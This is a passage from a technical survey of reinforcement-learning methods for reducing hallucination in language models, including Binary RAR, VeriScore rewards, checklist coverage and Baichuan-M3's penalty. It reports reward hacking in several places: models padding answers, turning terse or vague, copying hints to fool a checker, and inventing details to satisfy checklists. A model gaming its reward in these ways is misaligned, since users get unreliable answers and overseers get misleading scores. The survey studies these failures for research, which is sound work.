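| LongFact | MiMo-7B | 84.7% → 91.2% | 23.3 → 15.9 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 |

On LongFact, both models made over a quarter fewer supported claims. On biographies, Qwen3-4B's supported claims rose from about 4.8 to 6.1 per answer, while MiMo-7B's fell from about 3.8 to 3.1. Wang and colleagues manually reviewed the biographies and found that Qwen3-4B now refused about 30% of the requests and MiMo-7B about 20%. The models had also trained on short questions where "I don't know" earned a reward of 0.1 and a wrong answer earned 0, which led them to refuse biography requests too.

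Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep the answers informative. The first gave a point when a judge found the new answer more informative than the starting model's, regardless of accuracy. This barely increased the number of claims. They suspect the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the longer ones contained so many errors. The second rewarded the ratio of claims in the new answer to claims in the starting model's answer, capped at 1. This made the answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the three approaches on all three tests. This fits the Meta group's results, where a heavy reward for detail increased unsupported claims from 10.8 to 17.0 per answer.

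The researchers also tested whether the checker should read the chain of thought. Checking every claim in it helped on tasks with supplied texts but hurt on LongFact, possibly because the checker counted guesses that the model later corrected as errors. Having the model summarise its reasoning and checking only the summary gave more consistent results, and the table above shows the results for that version.

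Early runs with Gemini Flash, another Google model, as the verifier gave worse results than runs with GPT-OSS-120B, which judged more strictly.

### When the reward rises and correctness falls

Chen and colleagues found the irrelevant statements by reading answers and measuring something the checker ignored, since a rising reward would not have revealed them. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study this situation mathematically. They assume a fixed checker that accepts or rejects whole answers, and that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

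Let $p$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Training raises $p$, but the share of answers that are correct is $p(1-q)$. Correctness falls at any moment when

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the rate at which correct answers are lost as wrong ones replace them among the accepted answers, and the right side is the rate at which rising acceptance adds correct ones. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 20% to 40%. Accepted correct answers then fall from 40% to 36% of all answers, even though the reward rises by ten points.

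Moya and colleagues also work out when $q$ grows. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which to change the model's parameters to raise the probability of correct answers, wrongly accepted answers and rejected answers. The wrong share of accepted answers grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. In factuality training, this could happen if a plainer, more encyclopaedic style made true claims easier to confirm and plausible false claims even easier to confirm. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$. Wrongly accepted answers that are already common contribute more to the training signal, which can make them even more common.

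The starting point therefore matters. In a simple simulation, correctness fell from the start when half of the accepted answers were wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and kept rising when 10% were wrong.

Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers on new prompts, but 2.2% were correct. Cheating was unusually easy in this task because the model could pass by copying the hint.

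They also prove that the training record alone can't reveal such a failure. If the checker gives the same verdicts in a case where every accepted answer is correct and a case where some are wrong, then the rewards, sampled answers and model updates are also the same, so no analysis of them can tell the cases apart. More verdicts from the same checker don't help. A KL penalty can't guarantee a fix either, because it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

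Independent checks of some answers supply the missing information. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers to learn whether they were correct, and used the results to push the model away from wrongly accepted ones. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the answers on new prompts were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

Factuality checkers violate one of the assumptions in this analysis because they also reject some true claims. Moya and colleagues note that total correctness can then also fall if a model loses wrongly rejected answers faster than it gains correct answers that the checker accepts. A model could lose its explanations this way, because checkers confirm them less readily than plain facts. The experiments did not include a factuality checker, and a checker that scores many claims in one answer may behave differently from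 one that accepts or rejects the whole answer.

The Meta group's study did not include a human audit, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation, citing the cost. At $4 per answer, having people check the 183 biographies from the starting model and the 183 from the trained model would cost about $1,500.

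## Rewarding only answers in which no error is found

The Meta group had to rebuild VeriScore before it was fast enough for online training. In October 2025, Chen and colleagues, a different team despite the shared surname, published *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, which introduced a method that needs less computation, called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). A verifier compares the whole answer with web documents in a single pass. The answer gets a reward of 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

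### One verdict per answer

The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4.1 picked out the ones that call for verifiable facts. For each prompt, the researchers saved up to ten web pages from a Google search, and dropped prompts with fewer than three reliable pages. BM25, which ranks text by shared words, then selects eight passages of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Qwen3-32B receives the passages, the prompt and the answer, and returns a short reason and a score of 0 or 1.

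Binary RAR needs far fewer verdicts than claim-by-claim checking. A run of 2,000 steps, with eight answers to each of 16 prompts per step, needs 256,000 verdicts, one per answer. If each answer contained 30 claims, a checker like VeriScore would need about 7.7 million, and would also have to extract the claims and run the searches.

Dropping the splitting step also removes the errors it causes. The verifier checks each statement in context, with its qualifiers and the name that "she" refers to. The score no longer depends on how finely a model splits the text, so adding "Moss is a plant" to a biography of Hanna Verlund, the invented botanist, can't raise the score.

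However, this reward carries less information. A biography with one wrong date gets the same 0 as one with twenty false statements, and the reward doesn't identify which statement caused the failure. A mistaken verdict also has a larger effect. One misjudged claim out of 30 changes a claim-based score by about three percentage points, but it can change this reward from 1 to 0.

### Contradicted or only unconfirmed

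The verifier is instructed to give a score of 0 only when an answer clearly contradicts the documents, such as by getting a date, name or outcome wrong. An answer can still score 1 if it adds information that isn't in the documents, and omissions don't count as errors.

Verlund's biography dates her doctorate to 1958 and her medal to 1974, but the evidence gives 1961 and 1976. These contradictions give the whole answer a reward of 0 under Binary RAR. The biography also claims that she ran the herbarium for twenty years, which the evidence doesn't cover. VeriScore would count that claim as unsupported, but Binary RAR ignores it. With the two dates corrected, the biography would get a reward of 1.

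An all-or-nothing reward that required support for every claim would be hard to train on. In the human labels for the VeriScore test, search results supported 55% of claims and contradicted 2.8%. If the claims in an answer were independent, a ten-claim answer at those rates would have a 75% chance of containing no contradicted claim but only a 0.25% chance of having every claim supported. With a reward that required full support, every answer would score 0 in about 98% of groups of eight such answers, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all the same.

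Many of the rejections would also be wrong. Amatya and colleagues had two members of their team label 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore was correct for 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A long, entirely true answer would therefore often fail a test that requires every claim to be supported.

When the relevant document is missing, a checker that looks for contradictions accepts a false claim, whereas one that requires support rejects a true one. If the model invents a love of sailing for Verlund, probably no document will contradict it. Eight passages can't cover everything in a long answer, so some errors about well-documented matters will also pass.

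This kind of verifier accepts nearly all correct answers and some wrong ones, which is close to what Moya and colleagues assumed in their analysis of verifier errors. The reward could therefore rise, as they warned, while the model fills its answers with invented claims that nobody has documented. A test that counts unconfirmed claims as wrong, like the one Chen and colleagues used on long answers, would reveal this.

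### The incentive to say less

Let $p_i$ be the chance that the verifier finds nothing wrong with claim $i$. If the claims are independent, an answer with $n$ claims earns the reward with probability

$$\Pr(r=1) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If ten claims each have an independent 95% chance of passing the fact-check, all ten pass about 60% of the time. Adding an eleventh claim with a 70% chance lowers this to 42%, and adding one with a 99% chance lowers it to 59%. Under the Meta group's three-part reward, adding a claim that was very likely to be supported raised the expected score, but here an additional claim can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

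The more doubtful a claim is, the more the model gains by leaving it out. Removing the 70% claim raises the chance of a reward by 43%, while removing a 95% claim raises it by only 5%. The reward therefore pushes the model hardest to leave out its guesses, but it also favors leaving out any other claim that might be wrong. "Hanna Verlund was a Swedish botanist" is more likely to be rewarded than any biography, and an answer with no factual claims always passes the check.

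The method relies on the KL penalty to preserve the content of the answers. The exact solution behind DPO shows how this could work. With a binary reward, it multiplies the starting model's probability for every accepted answer by $\exp(1/\beta)$, leaves the probabilities of rejected answers unchanged, and then rescales them all to sum to 1. So if the starting model was three times as likely to write one accepted answer as another, the optimal model is too. The 2026 conference version of the paper includes a similar theoretical result, that the method makes answers with errors less likely and preserves the distribution of the error-free ones.

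Suppose the starting model answers the request about Verlund with the single sentence 1% of the time and with a full biography 99% of the time. The verifier always accepts the single sentence and accepts one biography in five, so 1% of all answers are accepted single sentences and 19.8% are accepted biographies. In the exact solution, the probability of the single sentence never exceeds its share of the accepted answers, which is 1/20.8, or about 5%, however small $\beta$ is.

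Plain factual precision would have the same property if the checker made no mistakes, because every error-free answer would score 1.0. In practice, a support-based checker gives error-free answers different scores, depending on how easily it can confirm their claims. Binary RAR's guarantee is also limited, because it covers any answer the verifier accepts, including answers with invented claims that no document mentions.

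### Results on long answers

Chen and colleagues trained two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and measured their hallucination rates on biographies and on WildHallucinations, a set of questions about people, places, computing and other subjects, many of them obscure. They also ran ten other tests to see whether the training had damaged other abilities. In one of these, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compared the answers with those of a reference model, and the scores were corrected to remove the advantage of longer answers. The last column shows the average of all ten tests.

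| Model and training | Hallucination rate, biographies | Hallucination rate, WildHallucinations | AlpacaEval win rate | Ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 76.2 | 47.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.3 | 46.5 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, general quality judge | 80.4 | 50.3 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
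| GRPO, Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 81.9 | 50.5 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 61.1 | 32.6 | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 46.5 | 28.9 | 43.0 | 58.2 |

Binary RAR cut Qwen3-8B's average hallucination rate on the two long-answer tests from 61.9 to 37.5, a relative fall of 39%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval barely changed. Training with a reward from a language model that judged general quality without documents made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised that judge's score by only 0.1.

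The biographies became much shorter. The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so wrong or unconfirmed claims fell from about 21 to five. The test counted a claim as wrong if the evidence neither supported nor contradicted it. The reward had not penalised such claims, yet the model dropped most of them, which is good evidence against the worry that it would invent details no document covers. It may have learned to leave out whatever it was unsure of, whether or not a document could contradict it.

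A model could keep its number of correct claims while becoming vaguer, because "Verlund was born in Sweden" and "Verlund was born in Uppsala" each count as one. Chen and colleagues saw the opposite in the examples they read, where the Binary RAR model wrote detailed, structured answers and the VeriScore model wrote more superficial ones. In one case, the trained model avoided Qwen3-8B's mistakes about Connecticut and Rhode Island and added relevant examples of states named after royalty. These cases are only illustrations, but the steady AlpacaEval score is consistent with them.

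The other ability tests are less informative than they seem. Scores on mathematics and programming hardly changed under any of the methods, probably because the training prompts contained little of either, as the researchers note. On IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions such as a format, Qwen3-8B fell from 87.2 to 85.2 and Qwen3-4B from 86.1 to 84.7. With about 500 prompts in the test, changes this small could be due to chance.

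### Learning to say "I don't know"

On short questions, Binary RAR gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an explicit admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. This reward alone would favour admitting uncertainty every time. On PopQA, trivia questions about subjects of varying fame, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions after training, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. These figures and the hallucination rates imply that, out of 100 questions, right answers fell from about 20 to 18, wrong answers fell from 71 to 27, and abstentions rose from about eight to 55. On GPQA, graduate-level science questions, the trained model abstained on 27.5%, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 49.4% to 60.9%, and wrong answers fell from 50 to 28 in 100. When the test did not allow abstention, accuracy went from 20.2% before training to 20.6% after on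 PopQA, and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA, so the model had not lost the knowledge.

The 2025 version's abstract describes these results as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers, but these are percentage-point differences. The relative falls are 62% and 43%. The conference version gives 54.4%, which matches the relative fall in the average rate of incorrect answers across the two tests, from 60.6% to 27.6%.

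Some correct answers were lost, but far fewer than a model that abstained at random would lose. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, because the smallest change in behaviour that earns the reward is to keep the confident, correct answers and replace the doubtful ones. It also helps that Qwen3 could already express uncertainty before this training, so the method only had to make it do so more often.

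### Was the VeriScore comparison fair?

The comparison with the VeriScore reward is central to the paper's argument that an all-or-nothing reward is harder to exploit than a continuous one. The accuracy test favored models trained with the VeriScore reward, because the researchers used the same instructions for extracting and verifying claims in that reward and in the final test. Binary RAR still had a lower hallucination rate on biographies, by 5.9 points for Qwen3-8B and 14.6 for Qwen3-4B. On WildHallucinations, the two rewards were practically tied for Qwen3-8B, with hallucination rates of 29.2% and 29.5%. The researchers also stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps, half the usual length, because further training damaged the models' other abilities.

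The helpfulness comparison put VeriScore at more of a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues describe one variant of their baseline as rewarding the percentage of claims that the evidence does not contradict, instead of the percentage it supports. This suggests that the baseline reward was the plain share of supported claims, without the relevance term that the Meta group had added two months earlier. In the Meta group's ablation, adding that term raised the win rate from below 50% to above it, with little loss of precision.

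The fall in AlpacaEval from 54.7 to 42.2 under the VeriScore reward looks like the same problem. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which both use a language model to compare answers, account for about four-fifths of that model's total loss across the ten tests. A relevance term might have prevented much of this loss. Because such a term tends to lower precision slightly, the lead in accuracy on biographies would probably have remained, but the lead in helpfulness might have shrunk or disappeared. *Only Say What You Know*, which uses both methods as baselines, includes detail and relevance in its VeriScore reward to prevent overly short answers.

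The experiment does help show whether online training works better than DPO when both use the same kind of score, which the Meta group's comparison left open. Both methods used VeriScore here, and GRPO reduced the average long-answer hallucination rate by 21.3 points, compared with 8.5 for DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that remain in the preferred answers of DPO's data set, which was collected only once. But DPO also left the AlpacaEval win rate almost unchanged, at 53.0, while GRPO lowered it by 12.5 points. Online training optimized the model more strongly for the score, including the score's faults.

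### When the penalty or the reward changes

When the KL penalty was too weak, it did not counteract the incentive to say less. With $\beta = 0.001$, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, which lowered both the hallucination rate and the AlpacaEval win rate. With $\beta = 0.003$, the answers stayed informative.

The exact solution doesn't predict this. At either setting $\exp(1/\beta)$ is so large that the best model would write only accepted answers, in nearly the same proportions. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so the exact solution describes it only loosely, but the rescaling doesn't explain the mismatch. More likely, training never reaches the exact solution. It moves in small steps based on a few sampled answers, and writing less raises the reward on almost every prompt, while learning that a particular date is wrong helps only where that date comes up. The ablation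 shows that a model can cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers if the penalty is too weak, although Chen and colleagues write in their summary for general readers that models can't. The margin was only a factor of three, and the safe value may differ for other models and data, so anyone who reuses the method would need to search for it again.

The researchers also changed the reward in three ways. The first made the VeriScore reward binary, giving 1 to answers that scored at least 0.5. This reward remained sensitive to writing style and made the answers less useful. It is a weak test of rewarding only answers with no detected errors, because an answer can pass with half of its claims unsupported.

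Another version still split answers into claims, but rewarded the share that the evidence did not contradict. This reduces noise from poor retrieval, since every answer to a prompt gets the same reward if all the documents are irrelevant. However, the model added true statements barely related to the request, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Judging by contradiction doesn't prevent padding when the reward is a share of claims. Under Binary RAR, filler cannot turn a failing answer into a passing one.

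In the last version, the same verifier rated from 0 to 10 its confidence that the whole answer contained no error. The model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated more highly. This can happen because a smoother or more cautious answer might get an 8 instead of a 7 with no change in its facts, and GRPO amplifies the difference if the rest of the group scored about the same. With a binary verdict, style affects the reward only if it changes the verdict.

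None of these versions both gives a single verdict on the whole answer and requires every statement to have support. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a stricter reward that does both, apparently without a KL penalty, and the models' answers covered less of what the questions asked for.

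## Rewarding answers for covering what the question asks

Binary RAR relies on the KL penalty to keep answers informative, because its reward does not penalize omissions. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues, from Peking University and Xiaomi, tested a reward that gives the model in training credit for covering the points a good answer should include. Language models list these points in a checklist for each question.

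### What length and claim counts miss

Padding makes an answer longer and raises its number of claims and supported claims, as in the answer about Leon Wildes. In a biography of Hanna Verlund, the fictional botanist, three true statements about the history of Lund University count as much as three about her doctorate, her work at the herbarium and her medal.

To measure how much irrelevant material raises scores, Amatya and colleagues removed the claims that a language model had marked as irrelevant to the prompt. Factual precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that wrote long answers. These figures, like the filler counts from the same study, are probably too high.

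The relevance term in the Meta group's reward discourages such padding, but a judge's choice between two whole answers doesn't show what information the rejected one left out.

### From a checklist to a score

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a checklist from the question and, if there is one, a reference text. GPT-OSS-120B then merges the two lists, removes duplicates and keeps at most 25 points. It marks a point as required if either list did, and as optional otherwise. In a pilot on 75 questions, checklists from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash covered the content of answers from several other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

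A judge model then reads the answer. It labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradicted or not in need of a source, and marks each point on the checklist as covered or missing. If the answer covers $r_c$ of the $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of the $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage is

$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if } r_c < r_t \\[2ex] 0.8 + 0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if } r_c = r_t \end{cases}$$

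An answer that covers every required point scores 0.8 if the checklist has no optional ones.

Suppose the checklist for Verlund has four required points (her nationality and field, her education, her work at the herbarium and her research on mosses) and two optional ones (her medal and her place of death). A biography that covers everything except her research on mosses scores 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6, because optional points earn nothing until the biography covers all the required ones. Covering that research too raises the score to 1.0. "Hanna Verlund was a Swedish botanist" covers one required point and scores 0.2.

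### Five rewards on two models

Wang and colleagues call an answer fully grounded if the judge finds support for every factual sentence, either in the supplied text or, where there is none, in its own general knowledge. They compared five rewards. In the formulas below, $G$ is 1 for a fully grounded answer and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the number of supported sentences, and $R$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model.

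| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Grounding only | $G$ |
| Grounding and general measures | $G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1R$ |
| Grounding and checklist | $0.5G + 0.5C$ |
| Mixed | $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R$ |
| Checklist only | $C$ |

The reward with general measures adapts the Meta group's formula, but replaces the share of supported claims with the all-or-nothing $G$.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. Half of the 4,000 training prompts came with a document, and the other half were open requests from WildChat. The researchers then tested the models on questions about a supplied text, LongFact, biographies with a Wikipedia article supplied, and biographies from memory. Two further tests were less like the training data. CL-bench has tasks based on a supplied text and its own checklists for scoring them.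 In the creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed model.

| Model and reward | Fully grounded | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Grounding and general measures | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
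| Grounding and checklist | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| Mixed | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Checklist only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
| DeepSeek-trained Llama, before training | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| Grounding only | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Grounding and general measures | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Grounding and checklist | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
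| Mixed | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| Checklist only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

Training Qwen3-4B on the grounding reward alone nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers, but reduced coverage by more than a quarter and the creative-writing win rate by almost half. Training on the checklist alone had the opposite effect. The mixed reward improved all four scores on both models, though the Llama model's creative-writing win rate rose by only about one percentage point.

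The Llama results are less certain. The paper's appendix and discussion swap the labels of the grounding-only and general-measures results. For the mixed reward, the appendix figures average 0.451 for grounding and 0.436 for coverage, but the main results give 0.382 and 0.461. Whichever labels are right, the grounding-only and general-measures rewards both cut the number of factual sentences by more than half and coverage by at least 39%. In early runs with the grounding-only reward, Llama's answers became very short within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short answers. Without it, the results above would probably have been worse.

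The weights in the mixed reward determine how likely a new sentence must be to be supported before adding it raises the expected reward. Suppose a biography of Verlund covers two of the four required points, and one more sentence would cover a third. That sentence raises coverage by 0.2 and the reward by 0.08. If the rest of the biography has a 27% chance of being fully grounded, adding the sentence raises the expected reward when its own chance of support exceeds about 41%. If the rest has an 80% chance, this threshold rises to 80%. The model therefore needs to be more certain of each added sentence as it becomes more accurate. This assumes that the judge counts the point as covered even if the sentence is wrong.

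### Where grounding and coverage fell

Longer answers are less likely to be fully grounded, and the checklist-only Qwen model wrote 36 factual sentences per answer after training, compared with 16 before. The share of fully grounded answers fell from 0.214 to 0.097. If errors were independent and every answer had the average length, these shares would imply that about 91% of sentences were supported before training and about 94% afterwards. This estimate is rough because it averages over very different tests, but Wang and colleagues also report that the share of supported claims changed much less during training than the other two measures. The model may have become no less reliable per sentence, but each answer would still contain more errors, about 2.3 compared with 1.5.

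The average coverage figures also hide large differences between the tests. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over two judges.

| Test | Before training | Grounding only | Mixed | Checklist only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| LongFact | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Biographies, Wikipedia supplied | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Biographies from memory | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

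About 70% of the grounding-only model's loss of coverage comes from biographies written from memory. Coverage there collapsed under every reward, including the checklist alone, so the grounding reward can't have caused that part of the loss. Qwen's starting coverage of 0.39 on the biographies is surprising, because the larger Llama model covered only 0.05 before any training. Excluding the biographies, the grounding-only reward lowered Qwen's coverage from 0.48 to 0.43, and the mixed reward raised it to 0.65. The grounding-only reward did the clearest damage on questions about a supplied text, where answers shrank from about 9.5 factual sentences to 4.6.

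The checklist-only model's biographies, written from memory, each contained about 29 factual sentences but covered only 5% of the checklist. The judges evidently gave little credit for wrong details when they had a reference text to check against.

Some of the gain in coverage is to be expected, because the same models wrote the training and test checklists in the same way. CL-bench and the creative-writing test are more independent, and the checklist-only reward raised both models' scores on both. But Wang and colleagues describe no correction for length in the creative-writing comparison, and language-model judges often favour longer answers, so some of the rise from 0.208 to 0.376 may reflect longer stories.

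### The conflict with Binary RAR

Chen and colleagues concluded that an all-or-nothing reward preserves informativeness, because their models kept nearly all their correct claims and their AlpacaEval win rate. Wang and colleagues also used an all-or-nothing reward, but their models' answers lost content. The two experiments differ in at least six ways.

| | Binary RAR | Grounding-only reward |
|---|---|---|
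| An answer fails if | the documents contradict it | any factual sentence lacks support |
| KL penalty | 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, 0.003 for Qwen3-4B | none listed |
| Rule for stopping early | stop if any ability test falls by more than 10% | none described |
| Training prompts | WildChat requests that call for facts | half about a supplied document, half from WildChat |
| Models | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B and the DeepSeek-trained Llama |
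| Measures of content | correct claims per biography, AlpacaEval | checklist coverage, CL-bench, creative writing |

The KL penalty probably matters a lot. In Chen and colleagues' ablation, a penalty of 0.001 led to very short answers, yet they used that value for their main Qwen3-8B run. They presumably ran the ablation on Qwen3-4B, which would mean the smaller model needs a stronger penalty. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, apparently with no penalty.

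The stopping rule also weakens the claim that Binary RAR keeps a model's other skills. Chen and colleagues stopped training when a model lost more than 10% on any of their ability tests, so their results couldn't show a large loss that longer training might have caused. The rule doesn't explain why the final losses were so small, however.

The studies also used different measures. A biography can lose its most important claims while keeping the same number of correct ones, and Chen and colleagues did not measure this. In Wang and colleagues' study, however, Qwen3-4B showed no loss of coverage on LongFact, the test most like open questions to a chatbot. The conflict is therefore narrower than it appears from the average figures.

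*Only Say What You Know* adds a partial check by another group, which retrained four models with Binary RAR and with a VeriScore reward and scored them with F1@K. With Binary RAR, the average over five tests went from 60.6 to 59.7 for Qwen3-4B, from 65.6 to 65.8 for Qwen3-8B, from 67.5 to 68.5 for Qwen3-14B and from 61.5 to 68.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. The VeriScore reward came within 0.7 points of Binary RAR for all four models. F1@K neither collapsed nor consistently improved, but it can stay steady while precision rises and the number of supported claims falls.

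No experiment has changed one of these factors at a time, so the cause of the conflict is still unknown. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that, under an all-or-nothing factuality reward, the content of the answers depends on other safeguards, such as the KL penalty and the stopping rule. Scoring the Binary RAR models with checklists would show whether those safeguards preserve the important content.

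### Baichuan-M3's factuality penalty

Rewarding coverage without enough attention to accuracy can lead a model to add details it is more likely to get wrong. The Chinese company Baichuan trained its medical model Baichuan-M2 with checklist rewards. Once the model met the common criteria, it gained the remaining points by adding rarer clinical details, which increased the risk of hallucination. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes how the company changed the reward for the model's 235-billion-parameter successor.

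The first part of the reward, the task score, comes from a checklist. Each item has a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults, and the total is rescaled to between 0 and 1. A separate checker extracts the claims from the answer, searches authoritative medical sources and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain.

The simplest way to combine the two would be to subtract a fixed multiple of the share of refuted or uncertain claims. The Baichuan team identified two forms of reward hacking that this can cause. The model can add many true but unimportant statements, which lowers the share of bad claims without correcting any (dilution), or write shorter and less useful answers to avoid the penalty (conservatism). The Meta group had seen the same kind of padding, and Wang and colleagues later saw answers get shorter.

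To limit dilution, the team groups claims that mean nearly the same thing and counts each group once. It then weights each remaining claim $k$ by its similarity in meaning to the closest sentence in the answer. The penalty is

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k\, b_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight and $b_k$ is 1 if the claim is refuted or uncertain and 0 if it is supported. A claim that makes up a whole sentence has a high weight, while a detail inside a long sentence has a lower one. Take an answer with two main claims of weight 0.9 and two details of weight 0.5. One false main claim costs 0.32 and one false detail costs 0.18, whereas an unweighted share would charge 0.25 for either.

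This stops a model from lowering the penalty for its errors by rephrasing the same fact. It does less against other filler, because the weight depends on comparing a claim with the answer's own sentences, not with the patient's question. A true but irrelevant statement in its own sentence gets nearly full weight and still lowers the penalty.

To limit conservatism, the team multiplies the penalty by a factor that depends on the task score $R_{\text{task}}$:

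$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\!\left(10 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. At a task score of 0.75, $\lambda$ is below 0.01, so the model can learn the medical task with almost no factuality penalty. At 0.85, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and at 0.95 it is above 0.99.

When answers contain many errors, the formula can give a lower reward to the answer with the higher task score. If $R_{\text{fact}}$ is −0.3, an answer with a task score of 0.80 gets a reward of about 0.78, while one with a task score of 0.90 gets about 0.62. A model could then increase its reward by doing the medical task slightly worse. This matters less when errors are rare, since with $R_{\text{fact}}$ at −0.05 the answer with the 0.90 task score gets the higher reward.

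Training with this penalty cut refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with checklists written by physicians, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate ablation, a fixed penalty reduced hallucinations by a similar amount but severely lowered the HealthBench score. With no factuality penalty, the hallucination rate rose to about 8%.

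The evaluation used the same checking method as training, but with a stronger model to extract claims and with live searches instead of stored results. It divided the number of errors by the total number of claims, so adding harmless filler would still make an answer look more accurate. Some of the fall in the hallucination rate could therefore come from filler rather than from fewer errors.

Reusing verdicts to save time is another source of error. One training step can produce thousands of claims, so the checker stores its verdicts and reuses them for claims with nearly the same meaning. This cuts external searches by about 85%, but the checker can treat two claims with slightly different drug doses as the same. The team relies on its grouping and weighting to reduce the effect of such mistakes, although a dose may well be the main point of a sentence and so carry a high weight.

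### Mistakes in the checklists

Checklists can introduce errors because language models usually write them. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes two cases in which a poor answer earned full marks. One checklist lacked a necessary factual check, and the other left a definition too vague. *CARE* (2026) similarly distinguishes loopholes in individual items from a list that doesn't cover a new way of cheating. It proposes updating the checklists during training because cheating can change as a model learns. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that when a model grades itself against checklists, its gains may not carry over to stronger judges.

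The Baichuan team found that a checklist based only on the question became predictable. The team's earlier model learned to satisfy the items with long answers, defensive stock phrases and invented details. For Baichuan-M3, a language model looks for high-scoring answers that still have faults and drafts new items to penalize those faults, and medical experts review the drafts. An item is added to the checklist only if many answers violate it, and is removed once Baichuan-M3 stops violating it.

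Wang and colleagues kept their checklists fixed. The 2,000 open training requests had no reference text, so the required points came from the knowledge and assumptions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and a point was required if either model marked it as required. If one of them wrongly identified Verlund as the founder of a scientific society, the checklist would require the society's name, and the model being trained could earn credit by inventing one.

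## Teaching the model to hedge or leave out uncertain claims

The checkers described so far have no settled way to score hedges such as "probably". Suppose the model's biography of Hanna Verlund reads "She probably took her doctorate in 1958", but the evidence gives 1961. A checker can treat the hedge in three ways, and each teaches the model something different.

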